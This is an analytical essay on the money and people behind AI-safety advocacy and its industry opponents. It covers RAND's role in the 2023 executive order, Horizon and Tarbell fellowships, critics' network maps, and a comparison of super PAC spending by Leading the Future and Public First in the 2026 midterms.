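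President Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order, and that some of their colleagues worried RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism. A letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited Politico's reporting that RAND had also supplied substantial written drafts. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action expected from the White House next week". Both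 statements could be true if his staff did the work.

Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate panel on 19 September. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the testimony came only six weeks before the order, when RAND may already have been working on the drafts, and other experts may have been recommending the same things. A fairer test would count how many recommendations by witnesses outside the network also appeared in the order.

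The grants may not explain RAND's access either. Some of the staff involved, including Alstott, had worked in the Biden administration before joining RAND, so they already knew the officials who were writing the order. Open Philanthropy's money may have paid for their work on the order.

### What Matheny does to a map

Matheny has had posts at CSET, the White House, RAND, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Horizon. An analyst who drew a line between every two of these would get 10 ties from one person's biography. The number falls quickly under stricter rules:

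| Which posts count | Ties among the five organisations |
|---|---|
| Any post at any time | 10 |
| Posts he held at the same time | 3 at most (RAND, Anthropic's trust and Horizon) |
| The same, but only director's or senior posts | 1 (RAND and Anthropic's trust) |
| Posts he held in 2026 | 0 |

The third row excludes Horizon because its tax return for 2022 does not list Matheny as a director. Cruz's 2024 letter listed him as a member of Horizon's board, but the Examiner describes the post as a seat on Horizon's advisory board, which he has since left. Cruz also called him a current trustee of Anthropic's trust, based on the company's September 2023 announcement, but he had left the trust that year.

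Removing Matheny from the map would cut the tie between RAND and Anthropic's trust. CSET would still have ties to Horizon, through Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes, who both used to work at CSET, and to the White House through Buchanan. RAND also had a tie to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, who was an adjunct scientist at RAND while she sat on OpenAI's board.

### TechCongress, the AAAS and Schmidt Futures

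Horizon copied an existing model. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and TechCongress does the same for technologists. In 2023 the AAAS accepted money from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, to pay for AI fellows in Congress.

Stretton's rule would apply more strongly to those fellows than to Horizon's, because Google and Microsoft would gain or lose directly from AI laws, whereas Moskovitz's interest came from shares in Anthropic, and he had pledged any returns to his philanthropy. A strict version of the rule would also keep most scientific fellows away from the subject they know best.

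Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office, and had similar arrangements for others there (Winters 2022, *Playing Both Sides*). Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

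### What would show an effect

One method is to trace a bill's wording back to a fellow. An analyst would need the fellow's dated draft, the bill as introduced, and earlier versions from other sources to check that the wording did not already exist elsewhere, but congressional offices rarely release drafts. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

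The other method is to compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar ones that did not. Offices that want an AI fellow probably already care about AI, so a good comparison group would be offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. According to Open Philanthropy's call, each TechCongress fellow received seven placement offers in 2020, and 100 offices wanted one of the AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019. An analyst could count the AI bills that both groups introduced before and after the placements.

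Horizon alone is too small to show whether its host offices act differently from others. Suppose that 6 of its 15 congressional hosts introduced a bill on AI safety, against 3 of 15 comparable offices. If the nine offices that introduced bills were divided at random between the two groups, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear 43% of the time. A study would need to pool several programmes over many years.

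Nobody seems to have published either kind of study on Horizon, CSET or RAND. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, relied on interviews with fellows and others in the policy world. It found that Horizon had placed every fellow and that those who finished had stayed in policy or public service, which shows that they gained access but not what effect they had.

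### What became of the policies

The most visible policies that the network supported have mostly failed:

| Policy | Link to the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of advanced AI | Alstott's plan; Matheny recommended it to Congress | Congress has not passed it |
| The 2023 executive order | RAND's drafts | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Limits on chip exports | Buchanan | The Trump administration rescinded a major rule |
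| GAIN AI Act | Banks hosted a Horizon fellow | The Senate added it to a defence bill, but the final version left it out |

By 2024 the mood in Congress had changed. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who once said that advanced AI "freaked out" even him, told Politico he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Some form of licensing was in place by 2026, but Leicht's *The Flood* describes it as erratic and imposed "by executive fiat", not by the kind of law that RAND's researchers had proposed.

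These failures are strong evidence against Politico's headline, which said the network had taken over Washington. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it had some effect, because the same policies might have had even less support without it. A fellowship might also affect policy only decades later, if its alumni rise to senior posts.

The movement may have more power to block laws than to pass them. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law but overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks their opposition may have scared off supporters, but that the bill was never likely to pass.

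## Maps drawn by journalists, critics and the field itself

Politico's 2023 article on fellowships was an early map of the money and people in AI safety. Many others now exist, and four cover most of the range: a researcher's guide, a newspaper investigation, a polemical essay and a directory that people in the field made for their own use.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about media coverage of technology, published her "Ultimate Guide to 'AI Existential Risk' Ecosystem" in her newsletter, AI Panic. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

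In a September 2026 investigation for the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. The newspaper had already examined one of these groups, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, in late 2025 in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

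Also in September, Jill Glasspool Malone and Robert Malone published an essay that follows money from effective altruist donors to Anthropic, METR and the campaign to regulate AI. The directory at AISafety.com began in 2023 and sorts the field's organisations and projects into 16 categories.

| | Weiss-Blatt | Washington Examiner on Tarbell | Glasspool Malone and Malone | AISafety.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
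| Who gets in | Groups that effective altruist donors pay to work on existential risk | One fellowship, its donors and its 2025 fellows | Groups near Dustin Moskovitz's money, then Anthropic and METR | Groups that the editors or readers see as part of the field |
| Kinds of tie | Mainly grants | Donations, salaries, newsroom placements | Grants, jobs, political spending, access to models | None |
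| Amounts and dates | Totals since 2014 | Some, mostly as ranges | A few | No amounts; a "graveyard" for closed projects |
| Comparison | None; the totals leave out money for near-term AI harms | None with other AI reporters | Only with effective altruists' malaria work, which the essay praises | None |
| Chance to reply | Open Philanthropy responded in Fortune | Quotes Tarbell's director | METR's own published statements | Anyone can ask for a correction |
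| Claim beyond contact | A "well-oiled" machine behind media and policy | Fellows' stories amplify the donors' concerns | Money produces an apparent scientific consensus and dictates policy | None |

### What the records confirm

Weiss-Blatt's starting figure holds up. In Techdirt's *2023*, she estimated effective altruist funding for the field at half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. She drew on donors' websites and public databases and excluded money for nearer-term problems such as privacy and disinformation. Campos and Schiff's estimate of $330 million from Open Philanthropy by 2023 would be about two-thirds of her total.

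Her later totals are harder to accept. In a post on X, which *Test Information Space* reproduces, she added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. This raised one estimate from $500 million to about $1.1 billion, and another from $883 million to about $1.5 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the original totals consist of grants that funders made, while the $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency that the institute received from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute can spread its spending over many years, and any money it grants to other groups could be counted twice. Buterin's gift is also more than half of the $1.1 billion, so including it makes him the largest donor and puts him at the centre of the map instead of Moskovitz.

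The Examiner was right about who funds Tarbell. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a grants database maintained by people in the field, lists $26 million in gifts since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this (89%), far more than the $3.7 million that Protos found. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%. The Examiner put the Future of Life Institute's gift between $100,000 and $1 million and inferred from tax filings that it came after 2023. Manifund lists the gift as $150,000, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates it to 2024.

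The newspaper was wrong to describe Open Philanthropy as "run by" Moskovitz, its main donor. The phrase "Anthropic allies" is also doubtful. Moskovitz and Tallinn did invest early in Anthropic and are among AI safety's most influential donors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but an investor may disagree with the company, and Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI.

Glasspool Malone and Malone have their main figures right. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* confirms that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. They are also right that METR has not revealed who supplied most of its $71 million, and that AI companies give it free tokens. But many of the policies the network favours have failed, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that "it is money that is dictating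 the policy".

The essay's best, more modest argument is that "none of this requires a conspiracy", because people can sincerely share a belief while institutions built around it fund, train and employ them. This is a claim about selection, and the concentration of grants makes it plausible. But effective altruist donors also built up the case for malaria nets, which the couple praise because the results were measurable. If the same kind of funding can support both sound and unsound conclusions, the funding pattern can't show whether AI safety's are sound, which depends on the evidence about AI.

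The people behind AISafety.com claim the least, since their directory shows no ties between its entries and so can't be used to calculate density or centrality. They left Tarbell off the redesigned map, although they listed it as a funder elsewhere on the site, and added it when a reader asked. Tarbell is only partly a funder, since it has received more money than it has promised to give away. Still, its inclusion supports the critics, because it means that people in AI safety count a journalism charity as part of their field.

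### How the Tarbell Center works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism began in 2022. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, with salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell before newsrooms interview them. Hosts have included CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*. As with Horizon's fellows in Congress, the organiser chooses the pool of candidates and the host directs the fellows' work.

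Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that a "strict firewall" separates funding from fellows' work and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving said it has no part in coverage decisions. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

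These rules protect individual stories, but they leave Tarbell free to choose people and subjects. Its fundraising page on Manifund lists journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years among the problems Tarbell wants to address. An organisation with that view may find it hard to distinguish understanding AI from agreeing with its own position. Tarbell also sets the topics for its smaller reporting grants. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six for June 2026, including AI companies, AI policy, the labour market and China. The list is broad, but a funder can change what newspapers cover without editing any articles.

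Some donors are also sources for journalists. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation after several Tarbell journalists had contacted him for articles. He praised their accuracy and stressed that he did not mean they shared his opinions. The sum is tiny next to $26 million, but readers of an article that quotes him might want to know about it.

Tarbell is starting to fund newsrooms themselves. It plans to give them and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grant is $480,000 for an NPR video podcast, and NPR will receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). A newsroom that depends on a grant for a whole programme has more to lose if the funder is unhappy than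 one that gets a free reporter for nine months by hosting a fellow, so the firewall will matter more.

Nobody has shown that Tarbell's money slants coverage. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It classed deepfakes, data security, biased models and the energy use of data centres as topics popular with effective altruists. Weiss-Blatt excluded funding for several of these subjects from her totals because they are not about existential risk, so she and the Examiner define the network's concerns differently. The Examiner conceded that some stories were positive and that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter toward negative coverage. Tani also found fellows' stories that criticised Anthropic.

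A fair test would have readers rate how alarming they find articles by fellows and by staff reporters on the same desk in the same months, with the bylines hidden. Adding articles that the fellows wrote before they joined would help separate any influence of the fellowship from the selection of people who already wrote that way.

### From ties to conclusions

These maps often add unlike things together. The conservative group Bull Moose Project's June 2026 report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, does this on the largest scale. The *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* breaks the report's headline figure into $5.9 billion that donors have spent and $37.8 billion that they have pledged, so about 86% of the total is unspent. The report also credits Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, which must include its work on global health.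 The $43.7 billion total is about 80 times the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimate of what the field received in 2025.

Critics also treat past employment as current loyalty. Blaze Media's complaints about METR included an old house share and a chief executive's friends at university. A map drawn this way would wrongly show Anthropic as a branch of its rival OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders came from there.

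*Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) has the same problem. Wilcox describes a network that benefits Anthropic, and one of his examples is Jacob Coxon, who had just quit the company with a warning that AI could be catastrophic. Wilcox reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. This is better evidence of coordination than most maps contain, because it ties a named firm to a dated act. But the firm was publicising someone who had left Anthropic in alarm, which fits poorly with the claim that the network benefits the company.

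The hardest error to see comes from mapping outward from a suspected centre. Suppose ten organisations form a ring, each with ties only to its two neighbours. All ten have the same number of ties and the same betweenness, 8. A reporter who suspects organisation A follows its ties outward for only two steps. The resulting map is a chain of five with A in the middle. A's betweenness on this map is 4, its neighbours have 3 each, and the two at the ends have 0. If the reporter had started from any of the other nine, that organisation would have appeared at the centre instead.

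A map of AI safety could just as well start from Google, which owns part of Anthropic, has given credits to MATS, pays Epoch AI for work and has let METR test its internal models. All four would be one step from the centre, but few people would conclude that Google runs AI safety.

An organisation suspected of being central may really be central. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compared the main grantmakers without starting from any of them, and Coefficient Giving still came out far ahead. No comparable count supports putting Anthropic at the centre. An analyst could make one by starting from a list such as AISafety.com's, searching equally hard for every organisation's ties, and then calculating which are central.

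### The critics' best reply

Critics can answer that this standard favors people with access to the records. Outsiders see only traces, such as a tax filing, an old biography or a line on a donor page, and the people who could fill the gaps have little reason to do so. If a critic had to prove influence before raising a concern, hardly any conflict of interest would become public.

The missing names behind METR's $71 million are a good reason to ask METR who the donors were, but they are not evidence that the money came from Moskovitz. A map should list those donors as unknown.

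The reply is strongest on journalism, where failing to disclose funding is a fault even if the funding doesn't affect the coverage. In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. The Examiner noted that the article carried a disclosure, but Tani found that NBC had added it only after OpenAI complained. The tie was public, since Tarbell publishes a list of its funders, but a reader of the original article had no reason to look for it.

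Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. He may be right, and nothing Tani reported suggests that the story was wrong, but readers were still entitled to know about the financial connection. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls more broadly for coverage of AI risk to reflect the role of the effective altruist and rationalist communities in the debate. That would be difficult to apply fairly, since many people who worry about AI risk belong to neither. It would be simpler for newsrooms to disclose the connection in one sentence at publication whenever a fellow's article names one of Tarbell's funders or a company in which a major funder owns shares.

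## Applying the same method to industry-funded and pro-acceleration groups

Few network maps of AI safety apply the same method to its opponents. The investors and executives who want lighter regulation of AI have their own donors, political committees and allies in government. In the 2026 midterm elections they spent millions against candidates whom safety groups supported. Election spending is a good way to compare the two sides, because both must file the same forms with the Federal Election Commission.

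The industry side has few donors, and almost all of them are publicly known. Most of the money for the safety side's election advertising came from donors who have not been publicly named.

### Four rules for both sides

| Rule | How it applies to both sides | The error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Donations from August 2025 to autumn 2026; spending through the November election | Setting one side's lifetime total against the other's single year |
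| Kinds of tie | Donations, transfers between committees, spending on candidates and jobs, each counted separately | Treating an old job as equal to a $25 million gift |
| Threshold | Donors who gave a network's committees $100,000 or more, with people from one firm or household also grouped together | Searching harder for one side's small donors |
| Undisclosed money | A separate category, which the analyst assigns to nobody | Filling gaps with a suspected donor |

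The last rule matters most because the two sides use different legal structures. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on election advertising but cannot give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. It must report its donors to the FEC. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that can campaign on issues and take some part in elections without publishing its donors.

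If someone gives $1 million to a super PAC, their name appears in its FEC filing. If they give the money to a 501(c)(4) that passes it on to the super PAC, only the nonprofit's name appears. Donor-advised funds hide the source of charitable grants in a similar way.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the main industry group, is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. It wants a single federal AI law that would override stricter state laws. It funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres.

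Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker by the researcher Molly White, lists the donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, apparently gave $250,000. These gifts total $75.85 million, and 99% of that came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

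Citation Needed puts the network's combined receipts at $80.8 million, about $5 million more than these gifts add up to. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that the lead committee sent Think Big two payments of exactly $5 million. The $80.8 million total probably counts one of those payments twice.

Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, wrote that official filings showed Leading the Future raising $125 million in the second half of 2025. The committee's filing shows $50.3 million (Leading the Future, 2026). According to NOTUS (2026), the $125 million was the committee's own figure and also covered affiliated super PACs and nonprofits.

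Pledges may explain much of the $75 million gap. Andreessen and Horowitz paid another $25 million in February 2026, and the Brockmans reportedly backed out of a pledge for a further $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). If the $125 million included both, about $25 million would remain unexplained. Some of that may have gone to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future helps fund and that campaigns against stricter rules. Its other donors are unknown.

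Leading the Future discloses more about its donors than about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

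The network's advertising shows why a shared funder is poor evidence of a shared outlook. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad praising the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA" and another praising the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". A map that linked candidates with a common funder would connect these two, along with every other pair of the 50 candidates on whom the network spent money.

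### Meta, the White House and Innovation Council Action

FEC filings omit most of Meta's political money because it is for state elections. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another group, the American Technology Excellence Project. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, found in June that both were dormant and that Meta's other two committees, in Texas and Illinois, had spent $1.9 million. Meta therefore adds $65 million to the industry side if the analyst counts plans, or $1.9 million if the analyst counts spending.

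Innovation Council Action is another 501(c)(4) with undisclosed donors. It supports the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation, and its leader, Taylor Budowich, is a former White House deputy chief of staff. Its income is unknown, so it belongs on the map without a dollar amount.

Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a senior White House adviser on AI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the president's AI and crypto adviser. An analysis that counts Ben Buchanan's move from Georgetown as a tie between a safety-funded centre and the Biden White House should also count Krishnan's move as a tie between Andreessen Horowitz and the Trump White House.

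Neither move shows that the former employer directed policy. Pigman reports that Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. That is direct evidence of his outlook, but he may well have held that view before he took the job.

### Public First

The main political network on the safety side began as a response to Leading the Future and has a similar structure. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values PAC (for Republicans). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead the nonprofit and runs Jobs and Democracy PAC.

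Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from spending these donations on federal elections, so the money that Public First Action has passed to super PACs should have come from other donors.

In spring 2026 this came to at least $5.5 million, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported. It has since more than quadrupled. The table adds up the donors listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* (2026), three pages of a campaign-finance tracker, to 30 September:

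| Committee | Total raised | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From other listed donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None | $3.91 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.25 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| All three | $34.06 million | $24.34 million | $4.35 million | $4.32 million |

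The $4.35 million is a transfer within the network, so adding it to the total would count it twice. The tracker attributes $28.66 million to sources outside the three committees, and 85% of that came from Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC's total is about $1 million higher than the sum of its listed donors' contributions. If named donors gave that money, Public First Action's share is 82%.

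Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argued that the safety group Public First Action asks AI companies for transparency while hiding its own donors. Transformer also pointed out that Leading the Future, unlike Public First Action, did not use a nonprofit to fund its super PACs.

Anthropic's restriction on its donation is also weaker than it sounds, because if its $40 million pays for staff, polling and issue campaigns, Public First Action can use more of its other money for elections. The group had raised $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That was before Anthropic's second gift, so other donors had probably given about $60 million.

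Anthropic employees gave $3.36 million of the $4.32 million from listed donors. Dario Amodei and the researcher Peter Lofgren gave about $1 million each. The largest named outside donor, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Some of the safety side's money was therefore a reaction to Leading the Future and would probably have gone elsewhere without it.

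### Donations straight to candidates

Super PAC totals leave out what individuals give directly to campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000.

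The median gift from Anthropic staff was $3,500, the most a donor may give a candidate per election. Their top recipients were Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, who led a similar bill in California. Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center also gave to both men.

These donations are good evidence that the employees shared an outlook, because each chose where to send the money. They are weaker evidence of coordination, because several public posts on LessWrong urged readers to support particular candidates and donors could have made the same choice independently.

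The count relies on the employer that donors report, and one person who had left for Anthropic was still listed under OpenAI for $17,500 of gifts. OpenAI is also the wrong comparison for the two camps, because many of the largest donors on its staff seem to work on safety and may be giving to the same candidates. An equivalent count for the industry side would cover staff at Andreessen Horowitz and the companies it invests in.

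### Is a president's donation the company's money?

Critics call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC and Public First Anthropic's. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The answer depends on whose gifts count:

| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the company | None reported | $40 million |
| The same, plus its president or chief executive | $25 million | $41 million |
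| The same, plus other staff gifts to the two networks' super PACs | $25 million | $43.4 million |

Any of these rules is defensible if the analyst applies it to both companies, but counting Brockman's gift as OpenAI's while treating Amodei's as private, or the reverse, is not defensible. The table also doesn't show which side some gifts went to. For example, the last row includes $5,000 that Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave to Public First, which is on the other side.

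In other cases too, a donor's employer is a poor guide to their views. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave Public First $250,000, and Todor Markov of Meta's superintelligence laboratory gave its two partner committees $100,000 in total. Meanwhile, their employers were backing a committee in California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

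### Which side spent more

Published totals disagree about which side spent more on the election:

| Count | For lighter regulation | For tighter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| PaidForPolitics, late October | $36 million | $25.6 million |
| Gage, 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| The two main networks only, after the election | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

The PaidForPolitics figures come from UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026). They are close to the totals for the two main networks, Leading the Future (from Citation Needed) and Public First (from Transformer's tracker).

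*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) also uses Transformer's tracker but adds groups that Gage calls "AI Populists", such as Guardrails Alliance, which formed to oppose Leading the Future. Public First accounts for only $26.4 million of Gage's $44.4 million total, and other groups account for the remaining $18 million or so. Gage treats the populists as a separate faction from AI safety, but the tracker labels both "pro-safety". Whether the safety side outspent the industry therefore depends on whether it includes opponents of data centres and job losses.

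Gage's industry figure of $27.9 million is probably too low. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny. Its total had therefore reached $34.8 million with a week left before the vote, and Gage's figure is close to the amount for primaries alone.

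*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October on the growth of safety spending and the unusual power dynamics it pointed to. The biggest single target was the New York primary in which Bores was running. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $13 million for him. Transformer's tracker lists $15 million for Public First, almost $2 million more.

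Bores lost, although his supporters had outspent Leading the Future. The result doesn't show that the spending against him worked, because nobody knows how he would have done without either side's money. He told The Intercept that it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) draws the boundary differently, counting OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one industry. That industry's companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to affiliated political groups. This grouping is reasonable for studying corporate money in politics, but it puts opponents together and cannot show what they disagree about.

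### How many independent funders?

The Herfindahl calculation used earlier for AI safety grants also works for super PAC donations. Andreessen and Horowitz together supplied 66% of Leading the Future's traced money, and the Brockmans supplied 33%. If each pair counts as one funder, the industry network is as concentrated as one with about 1.8 equal funders, the same figure as for AI safety grantmaking in 2025. Counting Andreessen and Horowitz separately raises the figure to 3.1.

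The same calculation for Public First gives almost no information. The network would have the equivalent of 1.1 funders if all the money from Public First Action came from Anthropic employees, and about 70 if it came from thousands of small donors. Public First Action could resolve this uncertainty by publishing its donors, or just the size of its largest gifts without names.

The number of large named donors is easier to compare:

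| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Named donors of $100,000 or more | 7 | 8 |
| Firms, households or employers behind them | 5 | 4 |
| Largest of these | Andreessen Horowitz, 66% of traced money | Anthropic staff, 12% |
| Money from undisclosed donors | None known in its super PACs | 85% |

Public First looks less dependent on its largest named source only because most of its donors are unnamed. The 12% is a minimum. Critics suspect that more of the money comes from Anthropic employees but can't prove it from FEC filings, and Public First can't disprove it without naming donors.

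Concentration among recipients also matters. Leicht argues that only a few safety groups have the political staff and legal structure to take large donations, so new donors' money will go to the same groups. He names Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, as the leading safety advocacy group. New donors could therefore reduce concentration among funders without adding much variety to what the groups campaign for.

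### Investors in both laboratories

Maps of either camp usually leave out the investors that connect them. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, both investors in OpenAI, announced in November 2025 that they would also invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively, in Anthropic. They gain if either company grows and lose if a law slows both. Google owns part of Anthropic, competes with it, and backs a political committee alongside Meta.

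Common ownership is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic coordinate. In Shi's study of listed companies, sharing a large shareholder made firms only slightly more likely to copy each other's decisions. Donors linked to the two laboratories also spent millions against each other in New York.

The shared investors weaken the claim that a financial path to Anthropic shows loyalty to its camp. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest source of money for the industry network, has invested in OpenAI, so the path from OpenAI's shares to Leading the Future is as short as the path from Anthropic's shares to Coefficient Giving. A critic who finds one suspicious should find the other suspicious too. A path through Microsoft or Nvidia leads to both laboratories, so it doesn't show which side the investor favours.

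### Where the comparison breaks down

Donations to super PACs are only part of either network. Companies also employ lobbyists, belong to trade associations and pay for some fellowships in Congress. Safety funders also pay for research institutes, training programmes and evaluators. Comparing all of Coefficient Giving's grants with Leading the Future's spending would therefore compare research funding with campaign spending.

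Comparing the density of the two networks would be worse, because the two sides organise the same work differently. Suppose that 40 people work on AI policy for one company and 40 others work for 40 small nonprofits, all with the same funder. The company appears as one node with no ties inside it, even though its staff share an employer, a building and a chief executive. Linking the nonprofits through their shared funder gives 40 nodes and 780 ties, so they look like a tightly connected bloc.

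An analyst can avoid this by counting people and money instead of organisations. That would require data on companies' spending on policy staff, which they do not have to publish in the detail available for nonprofits' grants. Lobbying reports cover part of this spending but leave out most of the kind of research and public relations work that a safety funder would pay a nonprofit to do.
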